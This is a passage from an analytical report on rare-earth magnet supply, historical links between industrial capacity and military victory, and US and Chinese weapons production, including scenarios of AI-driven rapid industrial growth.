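The supply of raw materials outside China is growing unevenly. S&P Global (2026) cites forecasts that the Australian company Lynas would raise its rare-earth output from about 12,000 tonnes in 2025 to 16,000 in 2026, while output at MP's mine would fall slightly. China's largest producer was expected to add 8,000 tonnes.

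China's share of rare-earth refining fell from over 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025, and could fall to 70 per cent by 2035 if planned projects open on time, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). Diversification is further behind in magnet production. The table shows the IEA's outlook for countries other than China, with capacity measured by rare-earth content.

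| Stage | Share of 2035 demand that existing producers would meet | Capacity in 2035 if announced projects go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | about 50% | over 50,000 tonnes |
| Refining | 25% | under 40,000 tonnes |
| Metals, alloys and magnets | well below 20% for magnets | about 18,000 tonnes |

The IEA estimates that meeting all of this demand from outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years. That is affordable, but the technology and equipment are hard to get. China banned exports of rare-earth processing technology in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. Only one company outside China sells the equipment for a key step that improves magnets, and it reportedly charges over ten times as much as Chinese suppliers.

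Kumar and Kotasthane argue that export controls work best when the buyer cannot make the product, as with advanced chipmaking machines, and worst when the supplier is merely cheaper. They put gallium and germanium in the second group. Magnets fall in between, because Japan and Germany already know how to make them but have few plants.

Recycling could cut the need for newly mined rare earths by up to 35 per cent, but only by 2050. Most of the scrap now comes from magnet factories, which are mainly in China. BMW and Renault already sell electric cars whose main motors have no permanent magnets. Such motors would also suit cranes and conveyors, where extra weight matters less than in a robot's arm.

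### Magnets for a million humanoid robots

Analysts commonly estimate that a humanoid robot contains 2 to 4 kilograms of magnets. At 3 kilograms per robot, a million robots would need 3,000 tonnes. The world makes very roughly 250,000 tonnes of these magnets a year. If China's 94 per cent share applies to the whole market, about 15,000 tonnes of that come from other countries.

| Humanoids built in a year | Magnets needed | Share of world output | Compared with output outside China |
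|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300 tonnes | 0.1% | 2% |
| 1 million | 3,000 tonnes | 1.2% | 20% |
| 20 million | 60,000 tonnes | 24% | 400% |

The United States made 300 tonnes of magnets in 2025, enough for 100,000 humanoids, or several times the number sold worldwide that year. An American robot industry could probably survive a cut-off of imported magnets at first if the government gave robot makers priority over other users. Even a million robots a year might be possible, though carmakers would have to accept fewer magnets or use different motors.

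Making 20 million humanoids a year would be impossible without Chinese magnets or a very large building programme. Magnets are about 30 per cent rare earths by weight, so the 18,000 tonnes of planned capacity in the IEA's outlook would make about 60,000 tonnes of magnets. That would be just enough for 20 million humanoids in 2035, with none left for cars, wind turbines or missiles.

### How much a cut-off would cost in a fast race

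In the episodes since 2010, a cut-off did the most harm in its first few months, and prices stayed high for a year or more. Building new plants takes even longer: MP expected to open its second magnet plant about three years after its agreement with the Pentagon. A three-year delay is damaging but bearable at today's growth rates, but a rival whose output doubled every year would grow eightfold in that time.

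Suppose export controls on magnets kept the United States from building any new robots for six months, and its industry stopped growing while China's kept doubling every year. China's manufacturing advantage would grow from 1.65 times to about 2.3 times, and the head start the United States needed would rise from 8.6 months to almost 15. This is a worst case, because American factories could keep using the robots they already had and keep building machines that don't need these magnets.

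Stockpiles could cover much of such a gap. The IEA estimates that a stockpile large enough to replace a year of exposed imports of magnet rare earths and magnets would cost all countries outside China about $200 million a year to maintain. The stockpile would run out sooner in an industrial explosion. If demand doubled every year, a stock equal to one year's use at the starting rate would last about nine months.

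A slow start would also give the United States time to prepare, because the first doubling of electricity in Binder's transition model takes longer than MP expected its plant to take. The danger is greatest if governments don't build magnet factories until robots are already multiplying.

So far, China has had reasons to use its leverage sparingly. It earns money from magnet exports, each restriction encourages customers to find other suppliers, and the United States can retaliate with controls on chips. These reasons would weaken if Chinese leaders expected the next two or three years to determine which country dominated the world economy. They might also want to keep all the magnets for China's own robots.

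## Industrial mass and technological quality in past wars and rivalries

A race in which China stopped selling magnets could also turn into a war, and many people expect the side with more industry to win a long one. The historian Paul Kennedy made the best-known case for this in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), arguing from five centuries of rivalry that long wars between coalitions of great powers usually went to the side with the larger productive base. Either side could win a battle, but over several years only the richer side could replace its losses.

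### Production in the Second World War

The Second World War is the clearest example. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, estimates that the Allied great powers, counting the United States and the Soviet Union from the start, had 2.4 times the GDP of the Axis powers in 1938. The ratio fell to 2.0 in 1941, after Germany had taken over France, and rose to 3.1 in 1944. The Allies had a larger advantage in most types of weapons than in GDP.

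| Made from 1942 to 1944 | Allies | Axis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major warships | 7,461 | 1,359 | 5.5 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 184,200 | 39,600 | 4.7 |
| Artillery and other guns | 1,208,000 | 395,000 | 3.1 |
| Combat aircraft | 299,500 | 114,600 | 2.6 |

Multiplying each country's 1943 GDP by the share it spent on the war gives an Allied total about 2.4 times the Axis one. That is far less than the ratio for tanks or ships, so greater war spending doesn't explain the Allied lead in these weapons. Harrison credits standard designs, specialised factories and assembly lines for the Allied advantage in numbers. German industry relied for longer on small firms and skilled craftsmen who kept improving the product, which made weapons expensive and scarce.

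The Soviet Union gained most from this. In 1942 its economy was about two-thirds the size of Germany's, and both countries put just over 60 per cent of their output into the war. Soviet factories still made 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns that year, compared with Germany's 6,200. Germany was also building submarines and heavier tanks, but that hardly accounts for a fourfold difference.

Germany then began to adopt mass production too. Between 1942 and 1944 its output of both tanks and combat aircraft roughly tripled, although its GDP grew by only 5 per cent. Some of the increase came from moving resources out of other work. Even so, a country can evidently get far more weapons from much the same economy by reorganising it, and Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to bring similar gains to factories in general. A ratio of total output such as 1.65 could therefore be a poor guide to how many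 weapons each side would make.

The First World War fits Kennedy's argument less well. Germany and Austria-Hungary made more field guns than the Allies and nearly as many rifles, yet they lost. But the Allies had more soldiers, 2.6 times as many new aircraft and almost all the tanks.

### Early victories and better weapons

For almost three years, the larger economies were losing the Second World War. Harrison (2019), in *World War II*, attributes Germany's and Japan's victories to surprise, speed and better military organisation, and places the turning point at the battles of Midway, Alamein and Stalingrad in 1942. By then, Axis conquests had considerably reduced the Allies' economic advantage. If every region had still produced what it did in 1938, the Allied side, including China and the colonies, would have had only 1.3 times the GDP of the Axis side.

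Captured economies were worth much less than that. French output more than halved between 1939 and 1944. Germany took 30 to 40 per cent of what France, the Netherlands and Norway produced during the war, but far less from the poorer farming regions of eastern Europe. A country that seized a rival's factories today might have similar trouble running them, especially if they depended on foreign chips or AI.

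The Allies' industrial advantage mattered in the end because they survived long enough to use it. Harrison thinks the Axis missed an early victory more because of military failures than economic weakness. If the Soviet Union had collapsed in 1941, as Russia had in the previous war, the Allies would have found it much harder to win through American production.

Germany built its advanced weapons in small numbers. It made about 1,350 Tiger I tanks, while the Soviet Union made over 50,000 T-34s. The Tiger had thicker armour and a bigger gun, but it weighed 55 tons and could travel only 100 kilometres on a full load of fuel, compared with 300 for the T-34. Germany also made about 1,400 Me 262 jet fighters, most of which never saw combat. Technical leads were also brief. In 1941 the Germans faced Soviet tanks better than their own, but by 1943 they had built tanks that surpassed them.

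How much better a weapon has to be to make up for smaller numbers depends on how it fights. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked this out during the First World War. If every weapon can fire at any enemy weapon, a larger force has two advantages, because it has more guns firing and the enemy's shots are spread over more targets. Its strength is then:

strength = quality × number²

A side with 100 tanks facing 200 would need tanks four times as effective as its opponent's. The Allies produced 4.7 times as many tanks as the Axis, so Axis tanks would have had to be 22 times as effective to offset the difference. If weapons instead meet one at a time, as in an ambush, being 4.7 times as effective would be enough. China's manufacturing advantage of 1.65 would require American weapons to be between 1.65 and 2.7 times as effective as Chinese ones, provided both countries turned the same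 share of their industry into similar weapons. Better AI could plausibly give American drones that advantage, because accuracy and coordination matter a lot for drones.

A large economy can also pay for technological quality. The atomic bomb cost the United States about $2 billion, less than 1 per cent of what it spent on the war, and nobody could be sure it would work. Germany, with a third of America's output and much of that already committed to the war, could far less easily afford such a risk.

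### Why aircraft and ships may have mattered most

In *How the War Was Won* (2015), the historian Phillips O'Brien argues that the famous land battles decided much less than people think. Aircraft made up around two-fifths of German weapons production by 1944, and tanks less than a tenth. The battle of Kursk in 1943 was one of the largest tank battles in history, but O'Brien puts German losses in its first ten days at about 300 tanks and self-propelled guns. By Harrison's production figures, German factories built that many in about ten days.

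In O'Brien's account, Allied aircraft and ships did far more damage by destroying equipment before it reached the front. They bombed factories and fuel plants, sank the ships that carried Japan's oil, and forced Germany to train pilots so quickly that many crashed. By the end of the war, Germany had thousands of new aircraft it couldn't fuel.

O'Brien probably underrates the armies. Most German soldiers who died in battle died fighting the Red Army, and Germany couldn't replace them as fast as it replaced tanks. Air and naval forces also needed bases, including islands and airfields that soldiers had to capture. But his main point about production holds up well, because bombing a factory eliminates all the tanks it would have made that year, instead of one at a time in battle.

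Factories would be even more valuable targets in an industrial explosion, because they would be building more factories. If industry doubled every year, destroying one factory at the start would leave its owner with eight fewer factories three years later. A rival that was falling behind would have a strong reason to attack early, and the leading country would have more factories to defend.

### Britain against China and the Soviet Union against the United States

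In 1830 China made about 30 per cent of the world's manufactured goods and Britain under 10 per cent, according to estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch. Britain nevertheless defeated China easily in the First Opium War (1839 to 1842). It began with a few thousand troops, and its force was never more than a small fraction of the size of China's army. The British iron steamer *Nemesis* could move up shallow rivers against the wind and destroy wooden junks that could not damage it. In 1860, near the end of the Second Opium War, British and French troops captured Beijing.

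Most of China's manufacturing in 1830 was done by hand in homes and small workshops, and much of it was cotton cloth. China could not turn that output into steamships or modern guns. The Opium Wars therefore suggest that a large share of world manufacturing is of little use in war if it consists of the wrong products. They are poor evidence that technology beats industry, because Britain was ahead in both coal-powered industry and weapons. Chinese industry today is heavily weighted towards metals, machines and electronics, so the comparison with the Opium Wars doesn't favour the United States much.

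The Cold War is a closer parallel because the Soviet Union had a huge heavy industry. It passed the United States in steel production in the early 1970s, and by 1980 it made about 148 million tonnes a year to America's 101 million. In the 1980s it had around three times as many tanks as the United States and, at its peak, some 40,000 nuclear warheads. But the Soviet economy as a whole wasn't catching up. Harrison's figures put GDP per head at 35 per cent of the American level in 1938 and 33 per cent in 1987.

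Soviet industry used its inputs inefficiently. Planners set many targets by weight, which encouraged factories to make heavy products. The country also fell far behind in computers and electronics. By the 1970s the United States was using electronics to make weapons that could hit individual targets at long range. In the Gulf War of 1991, American-led forces destroyed large numbers of Iraq's Soviet-designed tanks and lost very few of their own. Iraqi crews were badly trained and many of their tanks were old, so the war was not a fair test of Soviet equipment.

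The Soviet Union's fall shows that an economy can increase its steel and tank output for decades while falling behind. It doesn't prove that quality would have won a war, because the two superpowers never fought each other directly and the Soviet Union broke up partly for political reasons. China's lead over the United States in steel is much larger than the Soviet one was, but China also sells cars, batteries and solar panels in competitive foreign markets, which the Soviet Union never did on a significant scale.

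### Two ways to measure national power

Political scientists have tried to settle statistically whether mass or quality matters more. The most widely used measure of mass is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a country's shares of the world total in six things. The table shows the calculation for China and the United States, using rough figures for 2024 and counting everyone who lives in a town or city as urban.

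| Share of world total | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Iron and steel production | 53% | 4% |
| Energy consumption | 27% | 15% |
| Population | 17% | 4% |
| Urban population | 20% | 6% |
| Military spending | 12% | 37% |
| Military personnel | 10% | 6% |
| Average (CINC) | 23% | 12% |

The index rates China almost twice as powerful as the United States. Steel alone accounts for over two-thirds of the difference, and the index counts an American aircraft carrier only at its cost.

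Beckley, in *The Power of Nations*, argues that such measures overstate the power of poor, populous countries because they count everything a country has and leave out what it needs to feed, police and protect its own people. Suppose a large country produces 100 units and its people need 60, while a smaller one produces 60 and needs 10. The smaller country has 50 units to spare and the larger one 40. These needs are hard to add up for past centuries, so Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per head as a rough substitute. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a set of reviews of his later book, explains that he treats GDP per head as a sign of how efficiently a country's military works.

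Beckley reports that this measure predicts the outcomes of disputes and wars involving great powers over two centuries more accurately than CINC or GDP. He also reran statistical studies from leading journals and found that his measure fitted the data better in most of them. The next table shows this measure for four rivalries, based on Harrison's GDP figures for the twentieth century and Angus Maddison's for 1850.

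| Rivals | GDP alone | GDP × GDP per head | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and China, 1850 | China 3.9 to 1 | Even | Britain won both Opium Wars |
| Japan and China, 1938 | China 1.9 to 1 | Japan 1.6 to 1 | Japan occupied much of China |
| Germany and the Soviet Union, 1938 | Even | Germany 2.3 to 1 | The Soviet Union won, with allies |
| United States and the Soviet Union, 1987 | US 2.6 to 1 | US 7.7 to 1 | The Soviet Union broke up |

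Beckley's measure does better than GDP in both Chinese cases, though it rates Britain as only equal to China in a contest Britain won easily. It does worse on the eastern front. Harrison calls the Soviet Union an exception, because poor economies usually collapse under a massive attack, and credits its survival partly to coercion, planning and supplies from its allies. But this exception decided the largest land war in history, which makes it a serious problem for the rule.

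No measure predicts wars very well. *What Is Power* (The American Interest, 2009) cites Ivan Arreguín-Toft's study of 196 wars between unequal opponents, in which the weaker side won almost 30 per cent overall and more than half of those after 1950. Many were guerrilla wars, such as Vietnam, in which the stronger side had less at stake, so they are weak evidence about two industrial powers fighting for survival. The article also cites a RAND study which found that complicated indexes of power rank countries almost exactly as simple ones like GDP do.

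For the present rivalry, however, the result depends heavily on the choice of measure. In 2024 the United States had a GDP of about $29 trillion and 340 million people, and China had about $19 trillion and 1.41 billion people. On Beckley's measure the United States leads by about ten to one. If the same goods are valued at the same prices in both countries, Chinese GDP is about a third larger than American GDP, and the American lead on Beckley's measure falls to 2.4 to one. Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, argues instead that China's rise has already returned the world to two leading powers.

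An industrial explosion would weaken Beckley's argument. In the example above, suppose robots raised both countries' output tenfold while their people's needs stayed the same. The large country would have 940 units to spare and the small one 590, so the order would reverse. His formula would not reflect this reversal, because the ratio it gives for two countries stays the same if both grow by the same factor. Once a population's needs are small compared with what machines produce, the size of a country's industry is a better guide to what it can spend on weapons.

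### Ding's theory of how leadership changes

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which is about long-run growth rather than war, argues that economic leadership goes to the country that applies general-purpose technologies most broadly. These technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and make other inventions more valuable. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, describes Ding's view as a challenge to the usual theory that a country takes the lead by dominating the newest industries.

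Broad use of a technology could matter more than a large gain in one new industry. If a country doubles productivity in a new industry that makes up 5 per cent of its economy, total output rises by 5 per cent. If its rival raises productivity by only 20 per cent, but in industries that make up 80 per cent of its economy, total output rises by 16 per cent.

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) review Ding's evidence from three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain had many mechanical engineers, and associations that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, so machinery spread quickly. In the second, Germany had the top chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries and became the leading economy. In the third, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the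 1980s, but American firms in general adopted computers faster, and the United States stayed ahead. Ding also tests the theory on more countries by comparing their training of software engineers with how widely they use computers.

Japan is the most useful of these cases because the older theory wrongly predicted that it would overtake the United States. But Japan had only about half of America's population, so it would have needed about twice America's output per person to match its total output. The reviewer David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to catch up but that China is likely to.

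Ding thinks the United States is currently better placed than China to spread AI. China scores well on patents, scientific papers and research spending, but it trails in software engineering and in how widely its companies use information technology. Klaassen and McDonald also emphasize use over invention, but because they look at factories and the people in them, they conclude that China benefits.

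Drezner objects that Ding's theory works only in hindsight, since nobody can be sure beforehand which technologies will be general-purpose. He also finds it oddly apolitical, since people who lose out from new technologies may try to block them. Wei and Solingen would like Ding to specify in advance which schools and institutions spread technology well, because otherwise a country's success is the only evidence that it had the right ones. They add that governments can deliberately obstruct a technology and that a country may need foreign suppliers to adopt it.

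Timing is a bigger difficulty in applying Ding's argument to an industrial explosion. In his cases, a technology took decades to raise productivity across an economy, mainly because people had to learn to use it. If AI spreads that slowly, his verdict is a good reason to expect American leadership, but an industrial explosion would be a long way off. If AI can replace workers and help to install itself, training engineers would matter much less. Wei and Solingen raise this possibility when they ask whether AI's self-replication could become the main driver of its spread.

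The general-purpose technology would then be AI combined with robots. American companies may be better at adopting software, but Chinese factories install about nine times as many industrial robots, so Ding's theory, applied to factories, suggests that China would have the advantage. The office-based measures that favour the United States would matter more in the first stage, when AI was still directing human workers and companies had to reorganise around it.

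### Workers, time and nuclear weapons

The economies that fought all these wars depended on human labour, so armies and factories competed for the same people. In 1944 the five great powers still fighting had over 43 million people in uniform, which Harrison thinks was probably more than a third of their prewar men of working age. Robots that could build and operate weapons would remove this competition. Having a large population, or being willing to accept casualties as the Soviet Union was, would then be less of an advantage.

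Wartime economies also grew far more slowly than an automated one might. American real GDP rose by 72 per cent between 1940 and 1945, according to CEPR's *The Economics of the Second World War*, which implies a doubling time of over six years. American production of combat aircraft grew faster, tripling between 1942 and 1944, which means it doubled about every 15 months. But most of that increase came from a one-time switch of existing factories and workers to aircraft.

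An economy whose output doubled every year would become about 13 times larger in 44 months, the time between the attack on Pearl Harbor and Japan's surrender. At that rate, a head start of only twelve months would produce the same two-to-one advantage that the Allies had in 1941 and needed years to turn into victory.

Mobilisation might speed up too, though by less. The United States took from 1939 to 1943 to raise its military spending from about 1 per cent of national income to 42 per cent. AI could shorten the planning and retraining, but factories would still take time to build and convert. A country with the larger industry could lose the war before that industry had any effect if it began converting its factories a year late.

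Nuclear weapons change the value of industrial output more than anything else. In 1944, having five times as many tanks and ships let the Allies invade Germany's empire and demand unconditional surrender. No country could safely make that demand of China or the United States today. China has at least 600 nuclear warheads, and if it fired them all, a defence that stopped 99 per cent would still let six through. But having ten times as many drones and warships might still win a war over an island or shipping route.

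## Present weapons production in the United States and China

China publishes almost nothing about how many missiles, shells or military drones it makes, whereas American budget papers and audits give fairly exact figures. Ships are the easiest to compare, because outsiders can count them.

### What "232 times" measures

The claim that China has over 200 times America's shipbuilding capacity comes from a single slide by the US Office of Naval Intelligence, which circulated online in 2023. The Navy confirmed to The War Zone, a military news site, that the slide was genuine. The slide lists Chinese yards' capacity as about 23.25 million gross tons and American yards' as less than 100,000, which makes China's at least 232 times as large. A Navy spokesperson cautioned that the slide drew on public sources and wasn't an in-depth analysis, according to Fox News' *Chinese shipbuilding capacity over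 200 times greater than US, Navy intelligence says*.

Gross tonnage measures the volume inside a ship and mostly reflects merchant shipbuilding. The largest container ships exceed 200,000 gross tons, so on the slide's figures, building one would take all American yards together over two years. But American yards build few merchant ships and work mainly for the navy. Warships are also small for their cost, since most of the work goes into engines, radars and weapons.

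The gap in warships is far smaller. According to The Trumpet's *China’s Shipbuilding Capacity 232 Times Greater Than America’s*, the same slide projected 396 Chinese and 287 American naval vessels for 2025, and 475 Chinese and 305 to 317 American vessels for 2035. American ships are larger on average, so the US fleet weighs more, perhaps 50% more. Chinese yards launched roughly twice as much naval tonnage as American ones in the late 2010s. If output doubled every year, the United States would need a head start of one year to offset a twofold gap and almost eight years to offset a 232-fold one.

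Merchant shipbuilding capacity still has military value. Many Chinese yards build both merchant ships and warships, and merchant orders keep their workers and equipment busy in peacetime, according to CSIS's *Murky Waters*. CSIS's *China Dominates the Shipbuilding Industry* reports that foreign companies, including firms from allied countries, buy 75 per cent of the ships from these yards. In a long war, the yards could repair damaged warships and build simple transports, but they could build more destroyers only if the makers of radars, turbines and missiles also expanded. South Korean and Japanese yards could help the United States in the same way if they could keep working.

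### War games over Taiwan

CSIS ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan nearly two dozen times, with people playing each side and fixed rules deciding the result of each attack. Defense Daily's *U.S. Expends Most Long-Range Standoff Munitions in Weeks in CSIS Wargames* reports that the United States then had about 200 LRASMs (long-range anti-ship missiles) and over 4,000 JASSMs (cruise missiles that aircraft fire at land targets). In every run, the American side used up its LRASMs in less than a week. The Maritime Executive reports that its JASSMs lasted until the ninth day on average.

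In most runs the invasion failed even when the United States ran out of missiles, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The games covered only about the first month of the war. If China had kept fighting, it could have replaced ships and missiles while the United States waited two years for some of its replacements.

A war game can't predict a real war, because its results depend on the designers' guesses about how well each weapon works. The finding about missile stocks is more reliable than most, because it depends only on rough estimates of how many targets there would be and how many missiles the United States owns.

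### How the Iran war drained American stocks

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested those stocks. In the 39 days before an April ceasefire, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets. They fired over 1,000 Tomahawks (cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines) and about 1,100 JASSMs, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*.

Missile stocks are secret, so CSIS estimates them from budget documents. It adds up deliveries over the past 20 years, then subtracts 5 per cent for training and testing and the missiles used in past campaigns. AP's *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles* (2026) reports that, by this method, Patriot interceptors fell from 2,330 before the war to between 759 and 827 after more fighting in July. THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, fell from 452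 to between 234 and 278.

The Congressional Budget Office reached a similar result by comparing reported use with everything the Pentagon had bought. It found that the United States had used between half and two-thirds of its stock of four interceptor types since June 2025 and would need at least five years to rebuild it, according to Military Times' *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (2026).

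These estimates could be quite inaccurate. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* cites reports that the US launched over 150 THAAD interceptors in the 12-day war of June 2025, more than a quarter of the estimated stock. A study reported in Stars and Stripes' *US Used 14% of its THAAD Stockpile Against Iran, a Report Says* gives about half that share. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied in May 2026 that munitions were depleted, according to Noury (2026). But he has also said that replacing them would take months or years.

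China would be a harder opponent than Iran, whose launches of drones and ballistic missiles fell by over 80 per cent after a week. Jim Fein of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *Theater Missile Defense Inventory* (2026) that China could put the main US air base on Guam out of action within days, given current American stocks.

### Attempts to raise output since 2022

Artillery shells have been the longest-running test of whether the United States can expand arms production quickly. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American factories were making 14,500 standard 155 mm shells a month, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). The Army aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025. In March 2026 it was making 36,000 a month, according to Army Times (2026), fewer than the 40,000 it had reached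 by mid-2024.

The Army spent $4.5 billion on producing these shells between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026). Much of the shortfall comes from a $469 million plant in Texas that General Dynamics runs. It should have supplied metal parts for 30,000 shells a month, but it hasn't made any usable ones. A former employee told ProPublica that the plant had no standard practice and that workers took turns hitting a machine with a sledgehammer. General Dynamics missed eight deadlines and has now agreed to finish the plant with its own money, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

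Even the original target was small compared with wartime use. Ukraine was firing about 8,000 shells a day early in the war, according to Task & Purpose. At that rate, it would use up a month of current American output in four and a half days.

The push to make more missiles is newer. The table shows recent American output and the targets for several weapons.

| Weapon | Recent yearly output | Yearly target |
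|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptor (latest type) | about 600 | 2,000 by 2030 |
| THAAD interceptor | 96 | 400 |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | under 200 | over 1,000 |
| Navy hypersonic missile | 6 to 7 | 12 |
| Virginia-class attack submarine | 1.2 | 2 |

In July 2026 the Pentagon awarded Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for Patriot interceptors, according to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*. Boeing then won a $14.7 billion contract to triple production of the guidance seekers whose shortage had held up Patriot production in Japan. But 92 per cent of the Patriot interceptors in the 2027 budget request depended on a separate spending bill. When Boeing announced its contract, industry representatives warned that Congress hadn't yet funded the agreements, according to UNN's *Boeing to triple production of guidance heads for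 Patriot missiles*.

### Why money has worked slowly

After the Cold War, the Pentagon told arms companies to merge, and the number of large aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to 5. The remaining companies organised their plants for steady peacetime orders and kept little spare capacity, according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*. Companies still hesitate to expand because they fear building plants and then losing the contracts when the fighting stops, Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS, told Federal News Network (2026).

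*Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, by Cancian and Park, compares small and large missile orders. The United States bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year over the past decade, and won't replace those it fired at Iran until late 2030. It bought nearly 500 JASSMs a year over the same period. Although it fired about as many JASSMs as Tomahawks, it should replace the JASSMs within about a year. Steady government spending for years before a war therefore does increase production capacity.

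Several missiles also depend on the same few suppliers. The number of American companies making solid rocket motors, which power most of these weapons, fell from six in 1995 to two in 2017, according to Breaking Defense (2026). *The missile supply chain crisis in numbers*, by the consultancy AlixPartners, reports that both companies buy ammonium perchlorate, which makes up about two-thirds of the propellant by weight, from a single American plant. If that plant couldn't expand, extra assembly lines for Patriots and THAADs would compete for the same propellant.

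Congress has provided $500 million to bring in new motor makers, but many haven't yet shown they can produce in large quantities. Northrop Grumman, one of the two established makers, says it could expand and mainly needs longer contracts (ISS Tracker, *Northrop Grumman says industry ready to scale solid rocket production*). The company would profit from such contracts, but the JASSM record supports its argument.

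Skill also limits production. Government auditors found that missing and unclear work standards had delayed the Navy's hypersonic missile, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Texas shell plant had a similar problem with a much simpler product, a hollow piece of forged steel. AI could help write and teach such standards, but someone would still have to get the presses working.

### Drones and civilian factories

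Ukraine has expanded arms production much faster than the United States by making small, cheap drones. Its economy is less than a hundredth the size of America's, but its government reported making about two million drones in 2024. Ukraine and Russia each make and use hundreds of thousands a month, according to CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*. The Pentagon's main programme for small drones aims to field 340,000 by the end of 2027, about as many as either country uses in a month or two.

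Small drones suit mass production because workers can assemble them from civilian parts such as motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards. China makes most of the world's civilian drones and most of those parts, and both Ukraine and Russia have relied on them. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which then had to ration batteries to one per drone. American makers would also need motor magnets, most of which come from China.

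China's car industry could add a lot of capacity for making drones. Suppose an electric car's battery holds 50 kilowatt-hours and a small attack drone needs 0.2. China made 16 million electric cars in 2025, so 1 per cent of their battery capacity would be enough for 40 million drones. The real number would be lower, because drones need cells that release their energy faster. The drones would also need warheads, and 40 million warheads at 1.5 kilograms each would take 60,000 tonnes of explosive, which car and battery factories can't make.

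American carmakers could convert plants too, but they would have fewer battery and motor suppliers nearby. Neither country could easily use car plants to make Patriot-type interceptors, because seekers and rocket motors need specialised equipment and long testing.

Ukraine's experience applies only partly to Taiwan. The small drones that dominate the war in Ukraine fly about 20 miles, and the Taiwan Strait is about 80 miles wide at its narrowest. Drones already in Taiwan could hit landing craft near the beaches, but ships might not be able to deliver more once a war had begun. Longer-range drones cost more. The American LUCAS, a copy of Iran's Shahed, flies about 500 miles and costs $35,000 to $55,000, depending on the estimate. That is around a fiftieth of the price of a JASSM cruise missile, but the LUCAS's warhead weighs only 40 pounds, compared with 1,000 for the JASSM's.

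### American strengths and doubts about China

The United States is ahead in several weapons that are hard to make. In CSIS's war games, American submarines heavily damaged the invasion fleet, and China is still weak at finding them. Lockheed Martin has delivered several times as many F-35 stealth fighters as China has built of its closest equivalent, the J-20. The United States also launches about twice as many rockets into orbit as China does, and satellites help its forces find distant targets.

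American forces have fought often in recent years, while China last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam, and performed poorly. Cancian and Park think this difference may help deter China until the missile stocks recover. Doubts about Chinese equipment are harder to assess. In 2024 American officials told Bloomberg that corruption had left some Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel, but they offered no public proof.

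Peacetime output is a poor predictor of how a war will go. Once American aircraft had destroyed Iran's air defences, they could switch from JASSMs, at $2.6 million each, to guided bombs that cost under $100,000 and carry the same weight of explosive. The United States had plenty of these bombs, but it might never be able to use them against China, whose air defences are much stronger.

### What a one-year doubling time would change

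American shell output grew by a factor of two and a half in four years, a doubling time of about three years. If it had doubled every year from February 2022, it would have reached 100,000 shells a month by the end of 2024. If Patriot production doubled every year, it would go from 600 a year to 2,000 in 21 months, about half as long as currently planned.

Faster industrial growth would not by itself shorten the time between ordering a weapon and receiving it. The table shows how much a rival's industrial output would grow between an order and the first delivery, at today's lead times, if that output doubled every year.

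| Weapon | Order to first delivery | Growth of a rival's industry meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Barracuda-500M, a cheap cruise missile | about 1 year | 2 times |
| Patriot interceptor | over 2 years | more than 4 times |
| Tomahawk | 34 months | 7 times |
| THAAD interceptor | about 3 years | 8 times |
| Virginia-class submarine | 7 years or more | at least 128 times |

AI and robots could shorten some of these times, especially where manufacturers wait months for missile parts. Submarine construction times would probably fall least, because workers have to weld, fit and test large sections in order inside a cramped hull. A country that ordered a submarine at the start of an industrial explosion would receive it long after the balance of industrial capacity had changed.

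In a war in the first year or two, each side would therefore rely mostly on the submarines, aircraft and missiles it already had, plus whatever drones and cheap missiles it could add. The United States would benefit from its lead in submarines, but it might still be short of interceptors if the war came before about 2030. China could add drones faster because it already makes the parts.
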